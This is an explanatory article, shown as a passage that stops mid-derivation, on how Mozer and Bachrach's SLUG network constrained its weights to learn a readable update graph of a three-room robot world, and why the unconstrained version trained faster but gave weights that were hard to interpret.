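# Weight constraints for readable neural networks in early connectionist work, and their cost in training speed

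## What does a readable network look like?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Connectionism is research that uses such networks to model learning and thought. A connectionist network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. Ordinary training often produces weights that give good predictions but that a person can't interpret. Around 1990 some researchers tried to prevent this by restricting the weights' values. The clearest case is SLUG, a network that learns how a small simulated world responds to a robot's actions. Mozer and Bachrach (1991) report in *SLUG* that the restricted version ended with weights that a person can read as a wiring diagram, but it needed about 6,000 robot actions and sometimes failed, while the unrestricted version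 always learned in about 300. The easiest way to see what the restriction gained is to build a readable network by hand.

### Units, weights and training

Each unit's activity is a single number. *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience* (Hinton, 1992) describes how a unit computes its activity in two stages. The unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight on that connection and adds up the products, then converts the total into its own activity by a fixed rule. In a linear unit, the activity is proportional to the total. In a sigmoid unit, it rises along an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a large positive total gives an activity near 1 and a large negative total gives an activity near 0. Many networks also give each unit a bias, a constant added to the total regardless of the input.

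A weight matrix is the table of weights between two sets of units, with one row for each receiving unit and one column for each sending unit. Each row shows which units feed the receiving unit and how strongly. Input units carry the data and output units carry the answer. Between them there are usually hidden units, whose correct activity the task does not specify, so training determines what they represent.

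The error measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and the correct ones, usually as a sum of squared differences. Training lowers it by changing every weight a little, in proportion to how fast the error changes as that weight changes. Back-propagation finds all these rates in a single backward pass, which is faster than nudging the weights one at a time. It starts from the mismatch at the outputs and works back through the connections, multiplying by the weights on the way, to get each hidden unit's contribution to the error. Hinton traces the method to Paul Werbos's doctoral work around 1974. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made it widely known. The procedure does not favour weights that people can understand. Hinton's example network for recognising handwritten digits has only nine hidden units, but each has 256 incoming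 weights and 10 outgoing ones, so there are 2,394 weights in all.

People easily confuse three properties of a trained network. A network predicts well when its outputs match what happens. Its weights are readable when a person can tell from them what the network computes. Its activities are readable when a person can say what a unit, or a pattern across several units, stands for while the network is running. A network can have any one of these properties without the others. Touretzky (1991), in his *Introduction* to the journal issue that carried the SLUG paper, describes a case of readable activities. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained a network on strings from an artificial language and grouped its hidden activity patterns by similarity. They found a complex structure of states in these groups without having to interpret any of the weights.

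*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) still uses this distinction, separating methods that decompose activations (the current word for activities) from methods that decompose parameters (the weights and biases). According to *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), most work has focused on activations, and early readings of raw weights assumed that the meaningful parts of a network line up with its individual units. That assumption is true of the network described next, because its units are given meanings before they are given weights.

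### The three-room world

Mozer and Bachrach's main example comes from the computer scientists Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire. Three rooms form a ring, each with a light and a switch. A robot can move up to the next room (U), move down to the next room (D), or toggle the switch in its current room (T). Its only sensor detects whether the light in the current room is on, so it cannot see the other rooms or directly sense which room it is in.

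The world looks trivial to us because we already know about rooms and switches, but the robot does not. Mozer and Bachrach illustrate this with a puzzle in which the only actions are A and B and the sensation is 0 or 1. The actions A A B B A B A produce the sensations 1 0 0 0 1 0 1, and the reader has to work out how the sequence continues. The puzzle is a two-room version of the same world, in which A toggles the light and B changes rooms. They write that people generally find it extremely hard, even when they can choose the actions themselves.

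The standard model of such a world is a finite-state automaton, a diagram with one node for every complete state and, for each action, an arrow from every node to the state that the action produces. A complete state here consists of the robot's room and the setting of all three lights, so there are 3 × 2³ = 24 nodes and, with three actions, 72 arrows. The diagram predicts everything correctly, but Mozer and Bachrach, following Schapire, give reasons not to learn it. Many different automata produce the same behaviour, so there is no single right one to find, and the robot only needs the behaviour. More seriously, the automaton is redundant. It records the effect of toggling 24 times, even though toggling does the same thing whatever room the robot is in and however the other lights are set.

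Even as an automaton, this world needs fewer than 24 states. The robot can tell the rooms apart only by their lights, so two states that differ only in how the rooms are numbered will never lead to different sensations. Rivest and Schapire, in the 1994 journal version of *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, assume an automaton without such duplicates. Their equivalent of this world is a three-bit register with 2³ = 8 states, which the robot can rotate left or right but can see only the leftmost bit of. Mozer and Bachrach likewise count 2ⁿ states for n rooms in *Discovering the Structure of a Reactive Environment by Exploration*, their earlier and shorter account, whereas the 1991 paper gives n × 2ⁿ.

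Rivest and Schapire (1987) proposed an alternative, the update graph, in *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*. Its nodes stand for separate facts about the world, each true or false at a given moment, and each action copies values between nodes along labelled links. For the three-room world, the useful facts are whether the light is on in the current room (CUR), in the next room up (UP) and in the next room down (DOWN). All three are relative to the robot, so the graph does not use the room number.

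When the robot moves up, the light that was one room up becomes the current one, and the light that was current is now one room down. Since the rooms form a ring of three, the light that was one room down is now one room up. Moving up therefore rotates the three values by one position without changing any light, and moving down rotates them the other way.

Toggling is harder to express because it inverts the value of CUR, which copying a value cannot do. Rivest and Schapire's graph therefore needs a node that already holds the opposite value. Adding a complement for each light gives NOT-CUR, NOT-UP and NOT-DOWN, for six nodes in all. Toggling then swaps CUR with NOT-CUR and leaves the other four nodes unchanged. The complements of UP and DOWN are needed too, because one of those lights becomes the current one when the robot moves.

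For n rooms, the update graph has 2n nodes, so 32 rooms need 64 nodes, while the full automaton has more than 137 billion states. The saving depends on regularities in the world. Rivest and Schapire prove that the number of nodes can be as low as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states or as high as 2 to the power of the number of states, so for a world without any structure the update graph would be far larger than the automaton. They argue that the representation is useful because interesting environments tend to fall near the low end. As evidence, they report a program that inferred an automaton based on Rubik's Cube, with about 10¹⁹ states, in about two minutes on a DEC MicroVax.

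### The same graph as weights

To turn the graph into a network, Mozer and Bachrach give each node one unit. CUR is the output unit, since the robot can check its value against the sensor, and the other five are hidden. Each action has its own weight matrix, and the network uses whichever matrix belongs to the action that the robot has just taken. Where the graph has a link from one node to another, the matrix has a 1, and everywhere else it has a 0. This is the matrix for moving up, with each light next to its complement:

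| To ↓ / From → | CUR | NOT-CUR | UP | NOT-UP | DOWN | NOT-DOWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NOT-CUR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| UP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| NOT-UP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DOWN | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NOT-DOWN | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

And this is the matrix for toggling:

| To ↓ / From → | CUR | NOT-CUR | UP | NOT-UP | DOWN | NOT-DOWN |
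|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NOT-CUR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UP | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NOT-UP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DOWN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| NOT-DOWN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The matrix for moving down is the first matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, because moving down undoes moving up. In all three matrices, every row contains a single 1. SLUG's training procedure later had to find this pattern from random starting weights.

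The units are linear, and the whole operation of the network fits in one equation:

x(t) = W x(t−1)

Here x(t−1) is the list of six activities before the action, W is the matrix for that action, and x(t) is the list afterwards. Suppose that the current light is on, the next one up is off and the next one down is on. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, in the order of the table, x(t−1) is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0). The robot moves up. To get the new value of CUR, multiply the first row of the matrix by the old activities, entry by entry, and add:

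0×1 + 0×0 + 1×0 + 0×1 + 0×1 + 0×0 = 0

The single 1 in the row selects the old value of UP and discards the rest. The other rows work the same way and give x(t) = (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0). The network correctly predicts that the robot will now be in a dark room with a lit room on either side. If the robot next toggles the switch, the second matrix swaps the first two values, giving (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), which means all three lights are on.

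These weights are readable in a strong sense because a reader can work out facts from them that nobody explicitly encoded. In the first matrix, the 1s mean that CUR takes its value from UP, UP from DOWN, and DOWN from CUR. This loop has three links, so there are three rooms in a ring. Applying the second matrix twice leaves every value where it was, so toggling twice has no effect. Exact 1s also keep long predictions accurate. If the weights round the loop were 0.98 instead, a value carried through 100 moves in the same direction would shrink to about 13 per cent of its original size.

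Readable weights do not guarantee correct predictions, however. Rivest and Schapire's simulation theorem shows that the update graph and the current value of every node are sufficient for a perfect model. If the matrices are right but the value for the light upstairs is wrong, the network will make a wrong prediction as soon as the robot goes up. In this world, a robot with the right graph can correct such errors quickly, because it can sense the two unseen lights by moving up twice. SLUG had to learn the links and the values at the same time.

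### Why one link per action

Each row has a single 1 because of how Rivest and Schapire define a node. Their definition starts from tests. A test is a sequence of actions, possibly empty, followed by a sensor reading, which is the test's value. For example, "UU?" means move up twice and read the sensor. Two tests are equivalent if they give the same result from every possible state of the world. In the three-room world, "UU?" is equivalent to "D?" because moving up two rooms leads to the same room as moving down one. "TUU?" is also equivalent, since toggling the light in the starting room doesn't change the light in the room where the sensor is read.

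The unlimited number of possible tests fall into classes of equivalent tests, and each class becomes one node of the update graph. This environment has six classes, a number that Rivest and Schapire call its diversity. The simplest members of the six classes are "?", "U?" and "D?", which correspond to CUR, UP and DOWN, and "T?", "UT?" and "DT?". In the last three, the robot toggles the light before it looks and so gets the opposite value. The complement nodes therefore need no separate justification, because each one represents the result of a test that the robot could run.

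After any action, each node's new value is the old value of some node. For example, after the robot moves up (action U), the value of UP is the result of "U?" from the new position, which is the result of "UU?" from the old one. "UU?" is itself a test, so it belongs to exactly one of the six non-overlapping classes, in this case the one containing "D?". The new value of UP is therefore the old value of DOWN, and the graph has a link labelled U from DOWN to UP.

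By the same reasoning, every node has exactly one incoming link for each action. Mozer and Bachrach call this the one-input-per-action constraint. There must be a link because putting an action in front of a test always makes another test, and there cannot be two because one test would then belong to two separate classes. Any test in the class gives the same result, since two tests that agree from every state still agree after one more action.

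The rule applies to incoming links, which are the rows of the matrix, but not to outgoing links, which are the columns. The matrices above also have a single 1 in every column, but only because each action in this world can be undone. In another of Mozer and Bachrach's environments, a car radio, the robot can store the current station under a preset button. Storing copies the value and leaves the original in place, so one node feeds two others and its column has two 1s.

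### Halving the graph

Three of the six nodes are redundant, since NOT-CUR is always the opposite of CUR and the other two pairs follow the same pattern. Rivest and Schapire's graph needs them because its links can only copy values. Mozer and Bachrach also draw the graph with a complementation link, which passes on the opposite of a value. One such link from CUR back to itself toggles CUR, so the three complement nodes can be removed. Three is also the fewest two-valued nodes that would work, because the world has eight distinguishable states and two nodes could represent only four.

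In the weights, the change depends on how one writes "off". If off is 0 and on is 1, the opposite of x is 1 − x, and no single weight will turn x into that. If off is −1 and on is +1, the opposite of x is −x, and a complementation link is simply a weight of −1. (Mozer and Bachrach used −1 and +1 in their simulations because the network learned better that way.) The matrices shrink to three rows and three columns:

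| To ↓ / From → | U: CUR | U: UP | U: DOWN | T: CUR | T: UP | T: DOWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUR | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| UP | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DOWN | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The earlier example now starts from (+1, −1, +1). Moving up gives (−1, +1, +1) and toggling gives (+1, +1, +1). These predictions are the same as before, but the network uses half as many units. Across the three actions, it has 27 weights instead of 108.

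This network breaks the rules of the update graph, but it is if anything easier to read than the one that follows them. Each row still has one nonzero entry, whose sign shows whether the value arrives unchanged or reversed. A condition that allowed only the original 0s and 1s would rule this network out, which matters because SLUG learned complementation links once Mozer and Bachrach removed the restrictions on its weights.

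### A readable network without constraints

One might conclude that readable weights have to come from a designer, or from a training procedure that imposes a design. A well-known network from 1986 is a counterexample. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to decide whether a row of six inputs, each on or off, is symmetric about its middle. No input is any use here by itself, since what counts is whether it matches its mirror image, and so the task requires hidden units. The network had two, both of the sigmoid kind, and one output unit that was to come on for symmetric patterns. The initial weights were random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3. Training took 1,425 sweeps, a sweep being one pass through the whole set of examples, in this case all 64 possible patterns. Rumelhart and colleagues placed no condition on the values that the weights could take, and back-propagation arrived at these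 weights from the inputs to the hidden units:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| Second hidden unit | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

The weight from each hidden unit to the output unit is −8.8. The output unit has a bias of 6.4, and both hidden units have negative biases.

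A patient reader can work out the method from these numbers. In each row, inputs that mirror each other have weights of the same size and opposite sign, so a symmetric pattern adds up to zero. If inputs 1 and 6 are both on, for example, the first hidden unit gets 14.2 − 14.2 = 0. Negative biases then keep both hidden units off, and the output unit's positive bias turns it on. If only input 1 is on, the first hidden unit gets 14.2 and turns on. Its weight of −8.8 to the output unit outweighs that unit's bias of 6.4, so the output unit turns off. The second hidden unit is a copy of the first with the signs of the input weights reversed, so it responds to asymmetric patterns that give the first a negative input.

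The sizes of the weights are also in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 (roughly 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2), which prevents an asymmetric pattern from cancelling by coincidence. Each of the eight possible patterns on the left half gives the first hidden unit a different total, from −3.6 to 21.4, with no two totals closer than 3.4, so only the mirror image on the right half can bring the sum back to zero.

The symmetry detector has to be read differently from the update graph. Each 1 in the hand-built matrices can be read by itself as a statement about the world, but no single weight in the symmetry detector means anything alone. A reader has to compare the weights in pairs, notice the ratio and work out what it is for. The network is still readable, because a person can state exactly what it computes and why it never errs.

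In a longer account of the method, *Learning internal representations by error propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams describe another symmetry network for six inputs, which ended with the same ratio and the same opposed signs after 1,208 presentations of each pattern. They tried patterns of various lengths and found, "to our surprise", that two hidden units were always enough. They add that the solution was more elegant than any they had thought of themselves.

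Most of the examples that Rumelhart and colleagues give have hidden units with simple interpretations, but they warn that units without such interpretations are much more common, especially when a network has more hidden units than the task requires. Back-propagation has very little tendency to give each unit a meaning of its own. The pattern of activity across all the hidden units is usually what matters, and a reader can then learn very little from the weights into any one unit.

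## How did Mozer and Bachrach constrain the weights?

Mozer and Bachrach first experimented with standard recurrent networks, without constraining the weights. In these networks, some of the activities feed back as input at the next moment, which gives the network a memory. Mozer and Bachrach call these experiments "spectacularly unsuccessful". The networks failed to learn many simple environments, often predicted wrongly and needed a great deal of training.

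One standard design, Jeffrey Elman's, copies the hidden activities after each input and feeds them back in with the next one. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, trained such a network, with only three hidden units, on 60,000 strings from a small artificial grammar. It then accepted all 20,000 grammatical test strings and correctly classified all 130,000 random strings, 260 of which were grammatical. But they also found that the network tends to lose information that is irrelevant to the steps before it is needed. In the three-room world, while the robot toggles one switch over and over, the other two lights are irrelevant to every prediction, yet the network has to keep their values until the robot moves. This is only a likely cause of the failures, because Mozer and Bachrach do not analyse them.

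To fix this, Mozer and Bachrach built the form of the update graph into the network, using linear units and a separate weight matrix for each action. Given the right weights, toggling then leaves the other two values unchanged, however often it happens. *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, by Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, provides some independent evidence that separate matrices help. They studied "second-order" networks, which learned small grammars more easily than Elman's design. For strings of 0s and 1s, a second-order network amounts to two ordinary networks that share their hidden units, and each input symbol switches on one of the two.

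Mozer and Bachrach added the constraints to make the weights readable. Separate matrices were not enough, because they could hold any numbers.

### Three conditions on each row

The update graph requires a single 1 in each row and 0 everywhere else. Training changes weights by small amounts, so it needs this requirement in a form that a row can meet more or less closely. Mozer and Bachrach used three numerical conditions. For a row with weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, they are:

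1. The squares sum to 1: w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ² = 1.
2. The weights sum to 1: w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1.
3. No weight is negative.

Together these leave no choice but one weight of 1 and the rest 0. To see why, subtract the first equation from the second:

w₁(1 − w₁) + w₂(1 − w₂) + … + wₙ(1 − wₙ) = 0

No weight is negative, and since the weights sum to 1, none can be larger than 1. Both factors in every term are zero or positive, so every term is too. Such terms can add up to zero only if each is zero, which makes every weight either 0 or 1. Because the weights sum to 1, exactly one of them is 1.

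Mozer and Bachrach rely on a picture rather than a proof. A unit's two incoming weights can be plotted as a point, with w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical axis. The condition on the squares puts the point on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, the condition on the sum puts it on the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the condition on the signs puts it in the upper right quadrant. The circle and the line cross only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both satisfy the condition on the signs, so that condition is redundant when there are two weights.

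With three weights, the ban on negative values becomes necessary. The points whose squares sum to 1 now form a sphere instead of a circle, and those whose entries sum to 1 form a plane instead of a line. The sphere and plane meet in a ring of points. One of these is (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), whose entries sum to 1 and whose squares, 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, also sum to 1. A unit with this row of weights would blend three values into a number with no particular meaning. Forbidding negative weights leaves only (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

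The other two conditions are also needed. The row (0.6, 0.8) has no negative entries and its squares sum to 1, but it would add 0.6 of one value to 0.8 of another. The row (0.5, 0.5) has no negative entries and sums to 1, but it would average two lights. The conditions also exclude the complementation link, because its weight of −1 violates the conditions on sum and sign, so a constrained network for the three-room world needs all six units.

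### A penalty and a projection

Mozer and Bachrach enforced the conditions in two different ways. The rules on sum and sign are hard constraints, which means that every row satisfies them exactly after every weight update. The rule on the squares is a penalty, a term in the training error that makes some weights costly without forbidding them. If the length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, the penalty is

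Σ (1 − length of the row)²

with one term for each row of each matrix. The three-room world has three actions and six units, so there are 18 terms.

The program imposes the hard constraints by projection, replacing each row with the nearest row that satisfies them. For example, an update might leave a row of three weights at (0.7, 0.4, −0.1). The weights sum to 1, but one is negative. Raising it to 0 brings the sum to 1.1, and subtracting 0.05 from each of the other two restores the sum to 1, giving (0.65, 0.35, 0).

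Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, prove that this kind of adjustment always finds the nearest permitted row, and that no other permitted row is as close. The general rule is to add the same number (here −0.05) to every weight and set any negative result to 0, choosing the number so that the final weights sum to 1. They suggest picturing the weights as points along a ruler and sliding them all together until the ones to the right of zero add up to 1. Dividing the weights by their sum, as Mozer and Bachrach's term "renormalizing" might suggest, would give about (0.64, 0.36, 0), which is also a permitted row but is slightly further from the original.

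The projected row has a length of √(0.65² + 0.35²), or about 0.74, so it adds a penalty of (1 − 0.74)², or about 0.07, to the error. Rows that satisfy the hard constraints have a length of at most 1, and only rows with a single 1 reach that length, so the penalty discourages spreading weight across units. The shortest row spreads its weight evenly. With six units, each weight in that row is 1/6, the length is about 0.41 and the penalty is about 0.35.

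Lengthening a row of weights, treated as a vector, favours its largest weight, because the quickest way to do it is to increase each weight in proportion to its size. An increase of 10 per cent would turn (0.65, 0.35, 0) into (0.715, 0.385, 0), which sums to 1.1. Projection then takes 0.05 from each positive weight and leaves (0.665, 0.335, 0), so the larger weight has grown and the smaller one has shrunk. Unless the prediction error opposes this, it will continue until one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

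Mozer and Bachrach do not say why they didn't make all three conditions hard constraints, but the geometry suggests a reason. The nearest row that satisfies all three conditions has a 1 in place of the largest weight and 0s elsewhere, so every row would snap to this form after every update. If a small correction moved a row from (1, 0, 0) to (0.99, 0.01, 0), the next projection would undo it, and no series of small corrections could ever move the link to another unit. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, describe the same obstacle in networks that round their activities during training. Rounding makes the error flat around most sets of weights, with sudden jumps in between, so the slope of the error cannot guide training.

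### The training loop

The initial weights are random numbers between 0 and 1, adjusted so that each row sums to 1. Each unit's new activity is then a weighted average of all six old ones, and the matrices say nothing useful about rooms or lights. Training repeats the following cycle, which Mozer and Bachrach count as one step:

1. The program chooses an action at random.
2. The network applies the weight matrix for that action to its current activities. The new activity of the output unit is its prediction.
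3. The robot performs the action and reads its sensor.
4. The program compares the prediction with the reading to get an error, and adds the penalty.
5. Back-propagation works out how this error depends on the weights that the network used for the latest action and for the actions shortly before it.
6. The program changes the weights accordingly and projects every row.
7. It recomputes its record of recent activities with the new weights.
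8. It replaces the output unit's predicted activity with the actual sensor reading.

The program has to propagate errors back through several steps because the sensor checks only one unit. Suppose the robot leaves a lit room by moving up, comes straight back down, and the network predicts darkness. The fault may lie in the matrix for moving down, if CUR took its value from the wrong unit. Or it may lie one step earlier, in the matrix for moving up, if DOWN did not receive the old value of CUR. If the program propagated the error through only the latest action, it could change only the row that feeds the output unit, and the hidden units would learn nothing from the error. The program therefore uses back-propagation through time, which treats the last few steps as successive layers of one deep network and passes the error back through all of them.

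Mozer and Bachrach write τ for the number of steps it covers. For each environment they found a critical value of τ, below which learning suffered and above which it did not improve. They generally set τ to one less than the number of nodes in the update graph, which gives 5 for the three-room world. This was safe but required knowing the size of the solution in advance.

#### Keeping the record consistent

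Training was extremely unstable unless the program recomputed the activities after changing the weights. To pass an error back through five steps, the program needs a record of the activities at each step. The calculation is exact only if each list of activities in the record equals the weight matrix times the list before it. This stops being true when the weights change, because the old weights produced the record. If the weight from UP to CUR rises from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, the recorded value of CUR still reflects 0.5. The next update would then correct the network for activities that its present weights would not have produced.

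Most tasks avoid the problem because their sequences end, so a program can change the weights after one string and start the next afresh. The robot's actions, however, go on indefinitely. Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived a training rule for networks that run without a break, which needs no precisely defined training interval. Mozer and Bachrach kept a limited window and tried two ways to repair it. The first was to change the weights only about every 25 steps, so that the outdated activities had time to drop out of the record. The second, which worked better, was to keep the oldest list of activities in the record and run the network forward from it through the same actions with the new weights. They admit that keeping the oldest list is somewhat arbitrary, and they suggest two alternatives they had not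 tested, which are to choose the starting activities that change the rest of the record least or those that bring the outputs closest to the correct values.

The recomputation also helps SLUG find the right activities, which it is not given at the start. Mozer and Bachrach tried adjusting the activities directly, by the same method as the weights, but this brought no improvement. They think this is because recomputing already has much the same effect. If the weight changes are small and the constraints interfere little, running the network forward with the corrected weights must bring its outputs closer to the sensor readings.

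#### Replacing predictions with observations

At the end of each step, the program replaces the output unit's value with the sensor's reading, so the network starts its next prediction with the correct value for the current room. When the robot moves, the weights can pass this value on to the hidden units. Changing the weights could not alter a value set by the sensor, so the program does not back-propagate errors from later steps through the output unit.

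This makes the network depend heavily on its sensor. Replacing a prediction with a wrong reading puts a false value into the graph, and SLUG needs several correct readings to recover. Mozer and Bachrach report that, with 10 per cent of the readings wrong, SLUG could still learn the "little prince world", a planet with four locations, a rose and a volcano. But they say that noisy environments require a different training procedure, and they suggest averaging the prediction and the reading, giving the prediction more weight as it becomes more reliable.

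#### Why −1 and +1 worked better than 0 and 1

Mozer and Bachrach offer one explanation for why SLUG learned better when −1 stood for "off" and +1 for "on". At the start, the activities and weights are random, and none of the weights is negative. With −1 and +1, positive and negative activities tend to cancel, so an untrained unit stays near 0 and contributes little to the others. With 0 and 1, no activities are negative, so they can't cancel, and the unit passes on a value of around 0.5 that carries no information.

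This explanation fits the unconstrained network better than the constrained one. When each row sums to exactly 1, changing every activity x to 2x − 1 changes every weighted average in the same way. The same weights then make the same predictions in either code, except that the squared errors are four times as large with −1 and +1. In the constrained network, any advantage must come from this change of scale, which makes the prediction error larger relative to the penalty, or from the choice of starting activities.

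### The weights after 6,000 steps

Mozer and Bachrach print the learned weights as one diagram per action. Each diagram has six parts, one per unit, arranged roughly like a person with a head, two arms, two legs and a heart. The head is the output unit. The position of each white square within a part shows which unit feeds that part's unit, and the square's area shows how strongly. After 6,000 steps in a successful run, each part has a single full-sized square.

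Only the head has a known meaning at first, since the sensor defines it as the light in the current room. A reader finds the others by following the links. When the robot moves up, the head takes its value from the left leg, so the left leg must hold the light in the next room up. The left leg takes its value from the heart, and the heart from the head, which closes a loop of three. The two arms and the right leg form another loop of three. Toggling exchanges the head with the right leg and leaves the other four units as they were, so the right leg holds the opposite of the current light. The rest follows:

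| Unit | Source when moving up | Source when toggling | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Left leg | Right leg | CUR |
| Left leg | Heart | Itself | UP |
| Heart | Head | Itself | DOWN |
| Right leg | One arm | Head | NOT-CUR |
| That arm | The other arm | Itself | NOT-UP |
| The other arm | Right leg | Itself | NOT-DOWN |

The diagram shows the same two loops in the opposite direction for moving down. These links are the same as those in the hand-built matrices, although the program had received only actions and sensor readings. It had also found the correct activities for the current state of the world.

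The positions in the diagram are arbitrary. There are 120 ways to assign the five remaining roles to the five hidden units, all of which give the same predictions, and a different random start could have put UP in an arm. The constraints guarantee that each unit copies exactly one other, but a person still has to work out what the copied values stand for, which takes a few minutes with six units.

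#### Predictions that do not fade

Mozer and Bachrach report that once the weights and activities reach this form, the prediction error drops to zero, learning stops, and SLUG can predict indefinitely far ahead without getting worse. Its predictions stay accurate because a row with a single 1 copies one value without mixing it with any other.

The hard constraints alone do not give this accuracy. Suppose every unit in the two loops took 0.98 of its value from the right unit and 0.02 from that unit's complement. These weights satisfy both hard constraints, and each row adds only 0.0004 to the penalty. But every move would turn a value of +1 into 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and after 100 moves less than 2 per cent of it would remain. The hard constraints stop activities from growing, because an average cannot exceed the largest of its inputs, but they still allow repeated averaging to shrink them.

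Projection can make weights exactly 0 or 1. If an update takes a row of weights from (0.98, 0.02) to (1.01, −0.01), the nearest permitted row is (1, 0). Mozer and Bachrach describe the constraints as locking the network onto a set of weights once it has come close enough. The units' activities can also become exactly −1 or +1, because the sensor supplies only those values and the links copy them from unit to unit.

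Networks with free weights and graded activities often drift instead. Das and Mozer observe that they may slide from one state into another, especially on strings longer than those they were trained on. Zeng and colleagues saw this in 14 of the 15 networks they had trained successfully. The hidden activities formed a separate group for each state during training, but on sufficiently long test strings the groups merged and became indistinguishable. Zeng and colleagues fixed this by rounding the activities at every step, which keeps the states distinct whatever the weights are. SLUG needs no rounding while it runs, because its weights are all-or-none. Such weights suit only worlds in which facts change places without combining, so Das and Mozer list SLUG among the methods that make strong assumptions about their task.

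## What did the network learn when the constraints were removed?

Mozer and Bachrach removed the constraints by dropping the penalty and the projection. They kept the rest of the design, including the linear units and the separate matrix for each action. The six-unit network then learned the three-room world every time, in far fewer steps. They show its weights in the same person-shaped diagrams, with black squares for negative values. The diagrams now have black and white squares of many sizes instead of one full-sized white square in each part, so there is no single link to follow. Mozer and Bachrach call these weights "not readily interpreted".

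The free weights were also slow to settle. Without constraints to hold the weights at exact values, the updates tended to overshoot. Mozer and Bachrach therefore made the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, proportional to the mean squared prediction error, so the changes shrank as the predictions improved. They counted a run as successful if the network then predicted correctly for at least 2,500 more steps. A network can pass that test even if its weights are only very close to an exact solution.

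Three things can make such weights hard to read. The network used a structure that the update graph doesn't allow, it had more units than that structure needs, and a linear network can mix its units' values without changing its predictions.

### Links that reverse a value

The unconstrained network learned complementation links, so it needed only three units instead of the update graph's six. Rivest and Schapire point out that the update graph is the smallest possible model in which every variable copies its new value from one variable. The unconstrained network could be smaller because a weight of −1 let a unit take the opposite of another unit's value.

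Without the constraints, nothing in the training favoured the six-node version, because the prediction error depends only on the light in the current room, and three units can predict that light as well as six. Only the penalty and the projection had made the network store complements separately.

In the toggle matrix, one unit feeds itself through a negative weight. This weight is the most important number in the matrix, but it looks like a mistake to a reader who expects an update graph, where two units would exchange values and a negative weight has no meaning.

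### Three surplus units

With complementation links, the network needs only three of its six units. According to Mozer and Bachrach, the other three were either cut out of the solution or held information that other units already had. Either way, the matrices still contain numbers that a reader may try in vain to interpret.

A unit is cut out when its weights to the units that affect the predictions are zero. Its incoming weights can then have any values, because no prediction depends on them. Training doesn't change them either, because back-propagation finds a unit's share of the error by multiplying by its outgoing weights, and here the result is zero. Each cut-out unit therefore has 18 meaningless incoming weights, six for each of the three actions.

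Duplicate units cause a different problem. Suppose two units both hold the value of UP. When the robot moves up, CUR has to take that value, and any two weights on these units that add up to 1 give the same prediction. The weights could be 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 5 and −4, because 5 × UP − 4 × UP = UP. The network can therefore end up with a large positive weight and a large negative one, neither of which means anything by itself.

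Mozer and Bachrach also trained a network with only three units, leaving none to spare, and found its solutions much easier to understand. The one they print corresponds to the three-row matrices given earlier, with a single nonzero entry in each row. They note in the caption that the weights "have been cleaned up slightly to make the result clearer", but don't say what they changed. The figure is therefore good evidence that training without constraints found this structure, but it doesn't show how close the raw weights were to 0, 1 and −1.

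Some other runs ended with two negative links in the loop of three. This happens if, for example, the second unit holds NOT-UP instead of UP. When the robot moves up, CUR takes the opposite of this unit, the unit takes the opposite of DOWN, and DOWN takes CUR unchanged. The number of negative links in this loop is always even, because three moves up return the robot to the same room and so must return each value to what it was. Of the four ways to choose which of the two hidden units hold complements, one gives no negative links and the other three give two. All four are readable, but a person comparing two of them might think the networks had learned different things.

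### Mixing the units

Storing NOT-UP instead of UP is the simplest example of a change of basis, which replaces the activities with mixtures of the old ones and adjusts the weights to keep the predictions the same. Mozer and Bachrach show that a linear network allows a very large number of such changes.

Let x be the list of activities in a readable network with n units, and let W be its weight matrix for some action. Choose a matrix Q with n columns and at least n rows, and define new activities

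x′ = Qx

Each new activity is a weighted sum of the old ones. To preserve information, Q must give a different x′ for every different list x, which means it must have rank n. There is then a matrix Q\*, called a left inverse of Q, that recovers the old activities from the new ones. It satisfies Q\*Q = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged.

The readable network obeys x(t) = W x(t−1). Multiplying both sides by Q gives

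Q x(t) = Q W x(t−1)

Since Q\*Q changes nothing, it can go in after W:

Q x(t) = Q W Q\* Q x(t−1)

Here Q x(t) is x′(t), and Q x(t−1) is x′(t−1). The new activities therefore obey

x′(t) = W′ x′(t−1), where W′ = Q W Q\*

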